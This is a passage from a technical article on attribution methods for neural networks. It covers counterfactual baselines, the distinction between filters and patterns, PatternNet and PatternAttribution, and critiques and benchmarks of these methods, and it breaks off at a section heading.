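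Mothilal and Tan count how often a feature changes across counterfactuals, but a high frequency doesn't show that the decision depended on that change. In the two-feature example, changing either feature is enough to change the decision, yet nearly all of DiCE's counterfactuals changed both, so each feature scored about 0.97. The counts also don't show which changes belong together. The three-feature example has two minimal counterfactuals, one that changes feature 1 and another that changes features 2 and 3, so every feature scores one half, even though changing feature 2 alone would not change the decision.

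Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021), in *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*, use the counterfactual as the baseline instead. Their method, DAC, works as follows:

1. Train a cycle-GAN, a generator that translates images of one class into another and back, for each pair of classes.
2. Translate the image $x$ into a counterfactual $x^c$, and discard it unless the classifier gives the new class a probability of at least 0.8.
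3. Run an attribution method between the two images. With integrated gradients, the scores add up to the change in the new class's output from $x$ to $x^c$.
4. Keep the highest-scoring pixels as a mask, copy that part of $x$ into $x^c$, and check whether the classifier returns to the original class.

Step 3 makes the choice of baseline much less arbitrary, because the baseline is an example of the foil. Step 4 adds the test that other scores lack. Eckstein and colleagues repeat this test for masks of every size and measure how quickly the original class's probability recovers, on a scale where 1 is best.

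| Dataset | Integrated gradients, usual baseline | Integrated gradients, counterfactual baseline | Plain difference between the images | Random mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| Odd or even number of triangles | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Which of three shapes is missing | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| Synapses of fruit flies | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.41 |

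The counterfactual baseline did best on every dataset, but the fourth column shows that most of the gain came from the difference between the two images. On the first three datasets, subtracting one image from the other worked at least as well as integrated gradients, without using the classifier's internals. The test also favours methods that use the counterfactual, because copying a region that is identical in both images can't change the classifier's output.

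The method is more convincing on the synapse images. A network can identify from them which chemical a synapse releases, although human experts can't. Many of the generator's changes didn't affect the classifier, and attribution helped to separate these from the changes that did. In some images, the mask highlighted a slight change of brightness in the gap between the cells.

DAC depends on good translations between classes. Eckstein and colleagues dropped the images whose translation failed, which may bias the results, and they doubt that a cycle-GAN could turn an image of a mouse into one of a tree. Explaining a classifier with 1,000 classes would also require 499,500 cycle-GANs, one for each pair of classes.

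Sanderson, Mao and Woo (2025), in *GradCFA*, avoid the generators and work with tabular data. Their program searches for several counterfactuals at once, with penalties that keep them close, sparse, realistic and different from one another. At each of the $T$ steps, it also records the slope of the model's output with respect to each feature. The score is the size of the average slope:

$$\phi_i = \left\lVert \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\partial f(x'_t)}{\partial x'_{t,i}} \right\rVert$$

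This resembles integrated gradients but doesn't multiply by the distance that the feature moved. In the linear model $f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2 - 2$, the scores are therefore always 3 and 1, even if the user forbids changes to $x_1$ and every counterfactual changes only $x_2$. The search also starts from random values instead of the person's own data, so some of the slopes are computed at points unrelated to her data.

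GradCFA's counterfactuals did well in the published comparison, averaging 0.81 across five measures of quality on a credit dataset, against 0.71 for DiCE and 0.64 for the method of Wachter and colleagues. The Wachter method's counterfactuals were much closer to the original inputs. But GradCFA optimises all five measures directly, and Sanderson and colleagues tuned its settings on the test data. The measures also apply only to the counterfactuals, so a good result is not evidence that the attribution scores are right.

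## Patterns and filters: what a neuron detects and how it extracts it

Attribution scores and counterfactuals both describe how a model's output depends on its inputs. Neuroscientists often want a classifier to show which sensors pick up the relevant brain activity. They record from many sensors and train a linear model to tell, for example, whether a person is imagining moving the left hand or the right, then inspect the weights to identify those sensors. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, showed that the weights can be seriously misleading, because a sensor can have a large weight without picking up any of that activity. In their most drastic scenario, a surgeon relies on the weights to decide where to cut and removes the wrong tissue.

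### Signal, distractor and filter

Suppose one sensor records a brain signal mixed with the heartbeat, and a second sensor records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the brain signal exactly, so the best weights are 1 and −1. The weights are equal in magnitude, although the second reading contains none of the brain signal.

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, describe such data as a sum of two parts:

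$$x = \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} y}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\varepsilon}_{\text{distractor}}, \qquad w = \begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad w \cdot x = y$$

The signal is the part of the input that varies with the output $y$, and the distractor is the part that the weights cancel. The weight vector $w$ is the filter, and the signal's direction, (1, 0), is the pattern.

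A filter has to pass the signal at full strength, so $w \cdot (1, 0) = 1$, and block the distractor, so $w \cdot (1, 1) = 0$. Only $w = (1, -1)$ does both. If the distractor's direction were $(1, 2)$, the filter would have to be $(1, -0.5)$, even though the signal is unchanged. The weights therefore depend on the distractor as well as the signal.

Even the sign of a weight can be misleading. If the signal's direction is (1, 0.5) and the distractor's is (1, 1), the filter is (2, −2), so the second feature has a negative weight even though it rises with the output.

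A feature without any signal can also get the largest weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes differ in their average value of the first feature but not of the second, and the noise in the two features is negatively correlated. The best linear classifier gives the second feature twice the weight of the first. The first feature alone correlates with the class at 0.83, and the weighted sum at 0.92. A high attribution score for the second feature correctly reflects the classifier's reliance on it, but a scientist would be wrong to conclude that the feature differs between the classes.

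### Computing the pattern

With real data, nobody knows the signal's direction in advance. To estimate it, we look for a vector $a$ such that $a\,y$ accounts for everything in the input that varies linearly with the output. What remains must then be uncorrelated with $y$:

$$\mathrm{cov}(x - a\,y,\; y) = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad a = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(x, y)}{\mathrm{var}(y)}$$

Each entry of $a$ is the slope from a regression of one feature on the output. It gives the average difference in that feature between inputs whose outputs differ by 1. In the heartbeat example, if the heartbeat is uncorrelated with the brain signal, $\mathrm{cov}(x_1, y) = \mathrm{var}(y)$ and $\mathrm{cov}(x_2, y) = 0$, so the pattern is (1, 0), which is correct.

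The same filter can have different patterns in different data. If the two features are independent and vary equally, the filter (1, −1) has the pattern (0.5, −0.5). Both features then carry information about the output, and reading the weights as the pattern is not misleading.

In these formulas, $y$ is the model's output, not the correct label. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, argue that using the label would explain the task instead of the model. For a linear model fitted by least squares, however, the choice affects only the pattern's scale. Haufe and colleagues show that the pattern is then proportional to each feature's covariance with the label, which anyone can compute without training a model, so the pattern describes the data. The method is more useful for a neuron inside a network, since nobody has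 labels for what that neuron should output.

A pattern can also include features the model doesn't use. Suppose a worse model of the heartbeat data outputs $x_1$. This output still contains the heartbeat, so $x_2$ varies with the output. If the signal and the heartbeat have equal variance, the pattern is (1, 0.5), even though the model ignores $x_2$. Haufe and colleagues warn that noise left in the output will show up in the pattern, and suggest checking the model's accuracy before interpreting it.

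A test of the method used 100 simulated datasets with 64 sensors and a known signal pattern. The weights of an ordinary logistic regression had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true pattern. Penalising large weights raised this to 0.76. A penalty that sets many weights to zero raised it to only 0.65, so the model that looked simpler was still a poor guide to the pattern. The patterns computed from the same models had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99.

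The simulated data were linear mixtures of signal and noise, as the method assumes. Real recordings of electrical brain activity (EEG) are a better test, because physics determines what a single source in the brain looks like at the scalp. For five components of one recording, each pattern matched a single source with a correlation of at least 0.96, while the best match for any filter was 0.56.

Neuroscientists now call this calculation the Haufe transformation. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings and keeps only the absolute value of each entry, because the sign can depend on choices such as how the researchers labelled the classes. Filters and patterns also differ in language models. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) trained linear classifiers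 on the internal states of two models and compared each classifier's weights with its pattern. The median cosine similarity was 0.30 for one model and 0.23 for the other, where 1 means the weights and pattern point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles.

### Existing methods as guesses about the signal

Each neuron in a network is a linear model with its own filter, followed by a non-linear function. Kindermans and colleagues point out that explanation methods implicitly estimate which part of a neuron's input is signal, through what they call a signal estimator, $S(x)$. Multiplying each entry of the estimated signal by the corresponding filter weight gives attribution scores.

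The identity estimator, $S(x) = x$, treats the whole input as signal, and its scores are gradient times input. The filter-based estimator assumes the signal lies along the weights $w$, so $S(x) = w\,y/(w \cdot w)$. The linear estimator uses the pattern $a$, so $S(x) = a\,y$.

In the heartbeat example, if $y = 0.5$ and the distractor strength is $\varepsilon = 2$, the input is (0.5, 0) + (2, 2) = (2.5, 2).

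| Estimator | Estimated signal | What is left of the input | Attribution scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (gradient times input) | (2.5, 2) | (0, 0) | (2.5, −2) |
| Filter-based | (0.25, −0.25) | (2.25, 2.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| Linear (pattern) | (0.5, 0) | (2, 2) | (0.5, 0) |

All three pairs of scores sum to the output of 0.5, so we can't use completeness to determine which is right. Only the pattern recovers the true signal and gives the heartbeat sensor a score of zero.

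Each remainder in the third column is also a baseline, because the scores in its row equal $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, the formula from the lender's model, with that remainder as $x'$. Gradient times input compares the input with zero, the filter-based estimator compares it with the nearest point where the output is zero, and the pattern compares it with the same heartbeat without the brain signal. The last comparison seems the most sensible for someone studying the brain, but an engineer who wants to know what happens when a sensor fails might prefer zero.

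Kindermans, Müller and colleagues had already applied this argument to layer-wise relevance propagation in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (2016). They showed that the method's basic rule, which equals gradient times input in ReLU networks, implicitly assumes that the data contain no noise. They then trained a small network on handwritten digits with varying amounts of added noise and compared the heatmaps, though only by eye. The basic rule gave crisp heatmaps for clean digits but much worse ones as the noise increased, while a rule based on patterns changed less. For a 4, the pattern-based rule also marked the gaps at the top and bottom, which would turn it into a 9 or an 8 if filled. CEM's pertinent negatives carry similar information.

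### Scoring a signal estimator

In a trained network the true signal is unknown, and getting the output right doesn't identify it. Any direction $u$ with $w \cdot u = 1$ gives an estimated signal $u\,y$ that produces the correct output. Kindermans and colleagues therefore look at what is left after subtracting the estimated signal. If the estimate is good, the remainder should contain no information about the output:

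$$\rho(S) = 1 - \max_v\; \mathrm{corr}\big(w \cdot x,\; v \cdot (x - S(x))\big)$$

The vector $v$ is the weighting of the remainder that best predicts the neuron's output. The score is 1 if no linear prediction from the remainder works at all, and 0 if one works perfectly.

In the heartbeat example, the pattern-based estimator leaves a residual of $(\varepsilon, \varepsilon)$, which is uncorrelated with $y$, so it scores 1. The filter-based estimator leaves $0.5y + \varepsilon$ in both features. If the signal and the heartbeat have equal variance, this residual has a correlation of 0.45 with $y$, so the estimator scores 0.55.

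A serious flaw of the measure is that it penalises an estimator for leaving signal in the remainder, but not for including the distractor in its estimate. The identity estimator, for example, is not penalised even though its estimate contains the entire heartbeat, because its remainder is zero and cannot be used to predict the output.

### The two-part estimator

The inputs that switch a ReLU neuron on may differ systematically from those that leave it off. A single pattern averages over both groups. To see why this matters, feed the heartbeat data into a network with two hidden neurons and one output:

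$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \qquad f = h_1 - h_2$$

The output equals $y$ again. When $y$ is positive, only $h_1$ is active, and when $y$ is negative, only $h_2$ is. If $y$ is distributed symmetrically around zero, the linear estimator gives the output neuron the pattern (0.5, −0.5). At $y = 0.5$, its estimate of the signal in the hidden layer is therefore (0.25, −0.25), which assigns half of the signal to $h_2$ even though the actual values are (0.5, 0).

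Kindermans and colleagues fix this by giving each neuron two patterns:

$$S(x) = \begin{cases} a_+\, y & \text{if } y > 0\\ a_-\, y & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad\qquad a_+ = \frac{\mathbb{E}_+[x\,y] - \mathbb{E}_+[x]\,\mathbb{E}[y]}{\mathbb{E}_+[y^2] - \mathbb{E}_+[y]\,\mathbb{E}[y]}$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the neuron's own input and its output before the ReLU, and $\mathbb{E}_+$ is an average over the inputs for which $y$ is positive. The derivation splits the covariance of $x$ and $y$ into the part from positive outputs and the part from the rest, and requires the estimated signal to match each part separately. Explanations mainly use $a_+$, because the ReLU outputs zero when $y$ is negative. In the small network, $a_+$ for the output neuron is (1, 0), which gives the correct signal, (0.5, 0).

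The two-part estimator's formula uses the average of $x$ over positive outputs but the average of $y$ over all outputs, so a distractor whose average isn't zero can leak into the pattern. If $y$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the heartbeat averages 0.1, the estimator gives the heartbeat filter the pattern (1.15, 0.15) instead of (1, 0). The linear estimator still gives (1, 0), because covariance doesn't depend on averages. The leak could matter a lot inside a network, where ReLU neurons' outputs are never negative and so usually average above zero.

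### PatternNet and PatternAttribution

Both methods use these patterns to carry an explanation from the output back to the pixels. They work as follows:

1. Run many training images through the finished network and compute a pattern for every neuron. The network's weights don't change.
2. Run the image to be explained through the network and record which ReLU neurons are on.
3. Start with the logit of the class and pass it back one layer at a time, as in the calculation of a gradient. Where the gradient calculation multiplies by a weight, PatternNet multiplies by the corresponding entry of the pattern, and PatternAttribution multiplies by the weight times that entry.
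4. At each neuron, add up everything that arrives from the layer above, and pass it on only if the neuron is on.

For a neuron $i$ that is on and feeds neurons $k$ in the next layer, the two rules are

$$s_i = \sum_k a_{ik}\, s_k \quad \text{(PatternNet)}, \qquad r_i = \sum_k w_{ik}\, a_{ik}\, r_k \quad \text{(PatternAttribution)}$$

In the small network with a zero-mean heartbeat, both methods start with an output of 0.5. Two-part patterns pass 0.5 to $h_1$ and nothing to $h_2$, which gives (0.5, 0) at the input. Linear patterns pass only 0.25 to $h_1$ and the rest to $h_2$, which is off and blocks it, so the result is (0.25, 0) and accounts for only half of the output.

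PatternNet estimates the signal, in the same units as the input. PatternAttribution scores how that signal contributes to the output. The two results can differ even in sign. For the earlier filter (2, −2), whose pattern is (1, 0.5), PatternNet returns (1, 0.5) when the output is 1, because both features rise with the output. PatternAttribution returns (2, −1), because the filter's weight on the second feature is negative. For the worse model that outputs only $x_1$, PatternNet includes $x_2$ because it varies with the output, while PatternAttribution gives it zero because the model does not use it.

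A user therefore has to read the results of PatternNet and PatternAttribution differently. *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (Alber, 2019) displays PatternNet's output as a colour picture, scaled to the range of the original image, and PatternAttribution's as a heatmap. The library described in *iNNvestigate neural networks!* (2018) implements both methods.

For a single neuron, PatternAttribution's scores sum to the output because $w \cdot a = 1$. In a deeper network they may not, because inactive neurons block any attribution passed back to them, as $h_2$ did.

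### Two tests on VGG-16

Kindermans and colleagues tested the estimators on VGG-16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers and three dense layers (in a dense layer, every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer). They computed the patterns from half of the ImageNet training images, fitted the vectors $v$ for the quality measure on the other half, and evaluated everything on 50,000 validation images. Computing the patterns took three to four hours on four graphics processors. After that, an explanation takes about as much computation as a gradient.

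The first test applied the quality measure $\rho$ to the neurons of each layer. Signal estimates in random directions scored close to zero. The filter-based estimator scored higher in the first layer, but hardly higher in the later ones. The linear and two-part estimators scored much higher throughout the network. They were about equal in all but one convolutional layer, and the two-part estimator was best in the dense layers.

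The second test evaluated whole heatmaps. The researchers divided each image into patches of 9 by 9 pixels and, for each estimator, ranked the patches by their total PatternAttribution score. They replaced the patches with their average colour, highest-ranked first, and recorded how quickly the probability of the original class fell. After 100 steps, they had replaced about a sixth of the image.

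| Estimator | Quality measure, neuron by neuron | Blanking patches, whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Random | close to zero | worst |
| Filter-based | low after the first layer | better than linear |
| Identity | not reported | slightly better than filter-based |
| Linear | high | poor |
| Two-part | high, best in dense layers | best by a wide margin |

The linear estimator did well on the first test and poorly on the second, where even gradient times input beat it. Its first result is weak evidence that it found the right signal, because its formula comes from requiring the remainder to be uncorrelated with the output, and the quality measure tests for that same correlation. On the images used to compute the patterns, it would score a perfect 1 whether or not the signal was right. So would the two-part estimator, because matching both parts of the covariance also matches the whole. The first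 test therefore gives good evidence that filters are a poor guide to the signal in the later layers and that the learned patterns carry over to new images, but little evidence about which kind of pattern is better.

The second test does distinguish them. The small network suggests that the linear estimator fails because it assigns part of the explanation to neurons that are off. In a large network, it does this more along some paths than others, which can change the ranking of the patches.

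However, blanking patches doesn't test whether a method has found the signal. In the heartbeat example, suppose $y$ is still 0.5 but the distractor strength is −2, so the input is (−1.5, −2). The pattern-based scores are (0.5, 0) and rank $x_1$ first, but replacing $x_1$ with its average of zero raises the output to 2. Gradient times input gives (−1.5, 2) and ranks $x_2$ first, and replacing $x_2$ with zero lowers the output to −1.5. On this input, the test would favour gradient times input, although the pattern recovers the signal exactly. The two-part estimator's success therefore shows that its heatmaps find regions the network depends on, but not that they recover the signal, which is the theory's aim. Its lead may also be smaller than it seemed, since *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients* (Schwarzenberg and Castle, 2020) repeated the patch test and found that PatternAttribution performed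 about as well as several other gradient-based methods.

### One neuron at a time

PatternNet is meant to show the part of an image that varies with the network's output, as estimated from the training data. PatternAttribution is meant to show how much each piece of that part contributes to the output. Neither is meant to predict the effect of changing a pixel. Both give the heartbeat sensor a score of zero, even though raising its reading by more than 0.5 would make the output negative.

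Both claims also depend on the assumption that neurons are independent. The methods compute each neuron's pattern separately and then add up the results. The 2016 paper calls independence a "simplifying assumption", and PatternNet and PatternAttribution retain it. The assumption is unlikely to hold in a real network, where many neurons respond to the same things.

Suppose one neuron outputs $x_1$ and another outputs $x_2$, and the two features each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Computed separately, the patterns are (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), because each feature varies partly with the other. If both outputs are 1, the input is (1, 1). But adding the two estimated signals gives (1.5, 1.5), because the sum includes the features' shared variation twice.

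Haufe and colleagues have a formula that avoids this by treating several outputs together:

$$A = \Sigma_x\, W\, \Sigma_y^{-1}$$

The columns of $W$ are the filters, the columns of $A$ are the patterns, and $\Sigma_x$ and $\Sigma_y$ are the covariance matrices of the inputs and outputs. In the example, the formula gives the patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1), which add up to the correct input. Applying it to a whole layer of VGG-16 would require inverting a covariance matrix for thousands of neurons, and it does not treat positive outputs separately, as the two-part estimator does. With separate patterns, the double counting can recur at every layer on the way back to the pixels.

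## Whether pattern methods hold up in deep, non-linear networks

In a deep network, PatternNet and PatternAttribution pass an explanation back through a dozen or more layers to the pixels. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) found in *When Explanations Lie* that the resulting map is nearly the same whatever the later layers contain. Those layers determine which class the network predicts, so a map that barely depends on them can't explain the prediction.

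The finding also applies to several versions of LRP and to guided backpropagation, which modifies the gradient calculation by setting negative values to zero during the backward pass. It does not apply to the gradient itself, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, LIME or SHAP.

### How the later layers drop out

On the way back from the logit to the pixels, each layer multiplies a list of scores by a matrix. If $Z_l$ is the matrix for layer $l$ and $v$ is the list that picks out the class to be explained, the map is

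$$r = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n\, v$$

Some versions of LRP pass on only positive contributions, so their matrices have no negative entries. Suppose that every layer has two neurons and the matrix

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix}0.7 & 0.3\\ 0.3 & 0.7\end{pmatrix}$$

The explanation starts with scores of (1, 0) for class $P$ and (0, 1) for class $Q$. One layer down, the scores are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7). After three layers they are (0.53, 0.47) and (0.47, 0.53), and after five both are within 0.006 of (0.5, 0.5). Each layer mixes the scores using positive weights, which averages away the difference between the classes. If one of the two 0.3 weights in each layer is changed to −0.3, the two classes' scores stay at right angles through any number of layers.

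Sixt and colleagues prove a general version for non-negative matrices that differ from layer to layer. If the matrices approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles, their product approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every starting list into a multiple of the same vector. The later layers can then affect only the map's size and sign, and programs usually rescale a map before displaying it. The theorem concerns infinitely many layers, but convergence can be fast. In a simulation with random non-negative matrices shaped like the layers of VGG-16, the columns became parallel, up to rounding error, after seven multiplications. Convolutional layers slow convergence because each position exchanges scores only with its neighbours.

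Patterns can have negative entries, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, and Sixt and colleagues give a different argument for PatternNet. Apart from its scale, a neuron's pattern is its filter multiplied by the covariance matrix of its inputs, which turns any vector towards the direction in which the inputs vary most. All the patterns in a layer are therefore turned towards the same direction. In almost all layers of VGG-16, the matrix of patterns stretched its main direction over six times as much as the next one.

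The derivation contains a small error. It averages the neuron's output over positive cases only, but the published two-part estimator averages it over all cases. The difference adds a multiple of the neuron's average input to each pattern. This probably makes the patterns in a layer more alike, so the argument still holds.

Sixt and colleagues could not prove convergence for PatternAttribution, which multiplies patterns by weights entry by entry. The evidence for convergence is experimental and comes from a single set of patterns.

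### Two random starts, one map

Sixt and colleagues measured convergence by replacing the scores at a late layer with two lists of random numbers, passing both back by the method's usual rule and computing the cosine similarity of the results at each earlier layer. A similarity of 1 means the starting scores no longer affect the direction of the result. They tested VGG-16, the deeper ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network, using 200 images and five random lists per image.

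| Backward rule | Do the two lists converge? |
|---|---|
| LRP, positive contributions only | yes, among the fastest |
| PatternNet | yes, among the fastest |
| PatternAttribution | yes, more slowly |
| LRP, positive contributions weighted 5 and negative ones 4 | less strongly on VGG-16, considerably on ResNet-50 |
| Standard LRP (gradient times input) | no |
| DeepLIFT | no |

PatternAttribution's similarity still reached at least 0.99. In convolutional layers, however, the measure compares the lists at each position separately, so later layers can make one region of the map stronger than another even when similarity is high.

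In a second test, Sixt and colleagues explained the correct class and then a randomly chosen one, and measured how similar the two whole maps were, with 1 meaning identical. The methods that converge scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. The third test replaced the network's weights with random numbers, starting from the last layer, and divided the methods in the same way. In one example, randomising the last layer reversed the sign of PatternAttribution's map but did not change its shape.

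Few people had noticed the problem because most benchmark photographs show a single object, so a map that highlights the object looks right whichever class it is meant to explain. Researchers who did notice tried to repair LRP with the contrastive idea described earlier, subtracting the map for the other classes from the map for the chosen one, but subtraction can't recover information missing from both maps.

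### Why DeepLIFT escapes

DeepLIFT compares each neuron's output with its output on a baseline input and passes the differences back, with separate accounts for positive and negative scores. In a linear layer, the positive account follows the rule

$$r^+_l = m \circ \big(W_+^\top r^+_{l+1} + W_-^\top r^-_{l+1}\big)$$

where $W_+$ and $W_-$ hold the layer's positive and negative weights, and $m$ keeps the neurons whose output is above its baseline value. The second term lets negative scores from the layer above feed into the positive account, and a matching rule does the reverse.

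Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, so that scores were combined only with weights of the same sign. The altered DeepLIFT converged as fast as the worst methods. This is the best evidence for their explanation, because DeepLIFT was the only modified method that had passed the tests, and a single change to its rule made it fail them, as they had predicted.

Negative scores also have a drawback. The version of LRP that best resisted convergence on VGG-16 produced noisier maps. The clean outlines that make these methods attractive may come partly from the same averaging that removes information about the class.

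### The reply: information, not scores

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) argue in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* that such maps can still be useful even though they barely change when the network's weights are randomized. In their view, the maps show which information from the input the network uses and should not be read as scores.

A ReLU neuron without a bias is active only when its weight vector has a positive dot product with its input. Guided backpropagation and similar rules discard negative terms, so they add up the weight vectors of active neurons with positive coefficients. If a layer has many neurons whose weights point in random directions, the sum points in almost exactly the same direction as the input. Zheng and colleagues prove this for one hidden layer and argue that the alignment carries over from layer to layer. In a VGG-16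 with random weights, the maps look like the original photograph. In the trained network, the map of a bird kept the bird's edges but lost the leaves and branches behind it.

They also tested the claim that the later layers don't matter, this time by setting most of the weights to zero instead of randomising them. When they kept only 0.25% of the inputs to a dense layer, the maps lost much of their content. This is weaker evidence against Sixt and colleagues' theory than they suggest. Convergence in convolutional layers is largely local, so cutting off the scores that reach some parts of the image would blank those parts under either theory.

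LRP's original claim was that a positive score is evidence for the class. The reply defends a much narrower claim. If Zheng and colleagues are right, a strong value shows only that information from that pixel reached the active neurons, and the map doesn't explain why the network chose a spaniel rather than a cat. Even the narrower claim needs caution, because a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, still produces a recognisable picture. The missing background in the bird example is better evidence that the maps reflect training.

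Another experiment gave a classifier the maps from guided backpropagation as input, in place of the photographs. The classifier was right more often on images whose map alone was enough to preserve its decision than on the other images. The maps therefore contain information the network can use, though an edge-filtered copy of the photograph might too.

This analysis does not cover PatternNet or PatternAttribution, which replace or rescale weights instead of discarding terms. Sixt and colleagues suggest that PatternNet's convergence to one direction might be desirable if that direction is the signal, but one direction can hardly be the signal for all 1,000 classes that VGG-16 distinguishes.

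### Where the output is flat

PatternAttribution also inherits a weakness of the gradient. Schwarzenberg and Castle combine the heartbeat data with the function that Sundararajan and colleagues used against the gradient, which gives

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - (x_1 - x_2)\big)$$

When the brain signal $x_1 - x_2$ is above 1, the ReLU neuron is off, so PatternAttribution gives both sensors a score of zero. Integrated gradients avoids this but gives the heartbeat sensor a score.

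The proposed remedy, pattern-guided integrated gradients, averages PatternAttribution's modified gradient along the line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the distance. It gives the heartbeat sensor a score of zero, and it beat both parent methods on the patch test. But the distance includes the distractor, so the heartbeat now affects the other sensor's score instead. With a baseline of zero, the inputs (2, 0) and (4, 2) contain the same brain signal and get the same output, yet the first sensor's score is 1 for (2, 0) and 2 for (4, 2).

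### Shapes hidden in noise

Photographs don't come with a correct map of the relevant pixels, so Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, built images for which they knew those pixels. Each 64-by-64-pixel image contains one or two four-block shapes, a T or an L, on a background of noise or a photograph. The network has to solve one of four tasks.

| Task | What distinguishes the classes | Does a pixel's average differ between classes (noise backgrounds)? |
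|---|---|---|
| Linear | a T at top left or an L at bottom right, added to the background | yes |
| Multiplicative | the same shapes and places, but the shape weakens the background | no |
| XOR | both shapes in every image, each lighter or darker than the background; the class depends on whether they match | no |
| Moving shapes | a T or an L at a random place and rotation | hardly |

The last column shows why the non-linear tasks are hard for patterns. In the XOR task, a T is lighter half the time in both classes, so none of its pixels varies with the class, and a single pattern for an accurate model would be close to zero everywhere. *cc-Shapley* (2026) points out more generally that interactions between variables can create information that examining each variable alone would miss. PatternNet and PatternAttribution can avoid this problem because they compute patterns for hidden neurons.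 One neuron may respond to a light T, and the pixels of the T do vary with that neuron's output.

Some of the noise backgrounds are smooth, so neighbouring pixels have similar noise. A pixel just outside a shape then helps the network estimate and cancel the noise inside the shape, which makes that pixel a suppressor. The benchmark counts any score on such a pixel as an error. Clark and colleagues measured how far a map's total score would have to move to cover the correct pixels, and what share of it was already on them. They tested 16 attribution methods and four maps made without the model, including two produced by edge detectors.

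PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well on the linear task, as the theory predicts, but less well on most of the non-linear ones. The exception was XOR, where they did best of all the methods with a network of dense layers. The paper gives no XOR results for them with a convolutional network, because of problems with training in the software they required. Both methods did worse when the shapes moved than when the shapes stayed in place.

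Clark and colleagues' explanation for the XOR result is that the pattern methods learn both shapes completely and every XOR image contains both. But in all three tasks with fixed positions, the correct pixels are the same for every image, so a method that always returned one stored picture of the two shapes could get a perfect score. The task with moving shapes is a better test of whether a map explains the individual image. None of the four tasks tests the later-layer objection, because the correct map is the same whichever class one asks about.

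With moving shapes and smooth noise, a simple edge detector beat nearly every method. Clark and colleagues urge caution about this task, because the shapes had to stand out strongly for the networks to learn it. Still, the result is consistent with later work. *Feature salience* (2026) compared five attribution methods, including a version of LRP, with two baselines that ignore the model. It concluded that explanations depend on how much a feature stands out, not on how informative it is for the task.

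### PatternLocal

Gjølbye and colleagues avoid the backward pass altogether. Their method, PatternLocal, computes a pattern for a simple model of the network's behaviour near one input. It works as follows:

1. Fit a linear surrogate with weights $w$ to the network's behaviour around the input $x^*$, as LIME does.
2. Compute the surrogate's output, $\tilde y = w \cdot x$, for real examples from the training data.
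3. Weight each example by its closeness to $x^*$, using a function called a kernel.
4. Regress each feature on $\tilde y$ across the weighted examples. The slopes are the scores:

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{cov}_{x^*}(x,\, \tilde y)}{\mathrm{var}_{x^*}(\tilde y) + \lambda}$$

The subscript marks the weighting, and $\lambda$ keeps the scores stable when few examples are nearby. The later-layer objection doesn't apply because there is no product over layers. The surrogate describes the whole network, including its last layer.

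Their worked example is a small XOR problem with two independent signals, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and a distractor $d$:

$$x_1 = s_1 + d, \qquad x_2 = s_2 - d, \qquad x_3 = d$$

The class depends on the sign of $s_1 s_2$. The ideal classifier computes this product as $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$, so it uses $x_3$ only to cancel the distractor. Its gradient is proportional to $(s_2,\ s_1,\ s_1 - s_2)$. At an input with $s_1 = 2$ and $s_2 = 1$, the surrogate's weights are (1, 2, 1), and the suppressor $x_3$ gets half the weight of the top feature, $x_2$.

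If the signals and the distractor all have a variance of 1, multiplying these weights by the covariance matrix of the features gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&-1&1\\-1&2&-1\\1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

The suppressor disappears and the other two features keep their proportions. Gjølbye and colleagues present this as a proof for any kernel that depends only on distance. But the matrix is the covariance over all the data, and the method uses the covariance over examples weighted by closeness. For normally distributed data and a Gaussian kernel of width $h$, the weighted covariance is

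$$\Sigma_h = \big(\Sigma^{-1} + h^{-2} I\big)^{-1}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the ordinary covariance and $I$ the identity matrix. With $h = 1$, multiplying by the weights gives (0.58, 0.92, 0.17), so the suppressor keeps a score.

| Kernel width | Suppressor's score as a share of the largest |
|---|---|
| Surrogate weights alone | 50% |
| 0.3 | 41% |
| 1 | 18% |
| 3 | 4% |
| 10 | 0.5% |

With a very narrow kernel, PatternLocal just returns the surrogate's weights, because all the features vary equally and independently within a tiny neighbourhood. The suppressor's score reaches zero only in the limit of a wide kernel, when PatternLocal uses the whole dataset. A wide kernel does no harm in this example, since the surrogate already describes the network locally. Where the noise differs between regions of the data, a user would want a narrower kernel, which would give less protection from suppressors.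 The formula also assumes that the program first subtracts the weighted averages. Without this step, a narrow kernel gives scores proportional to the input.

### Gains on shapes, mixed results on brain scans

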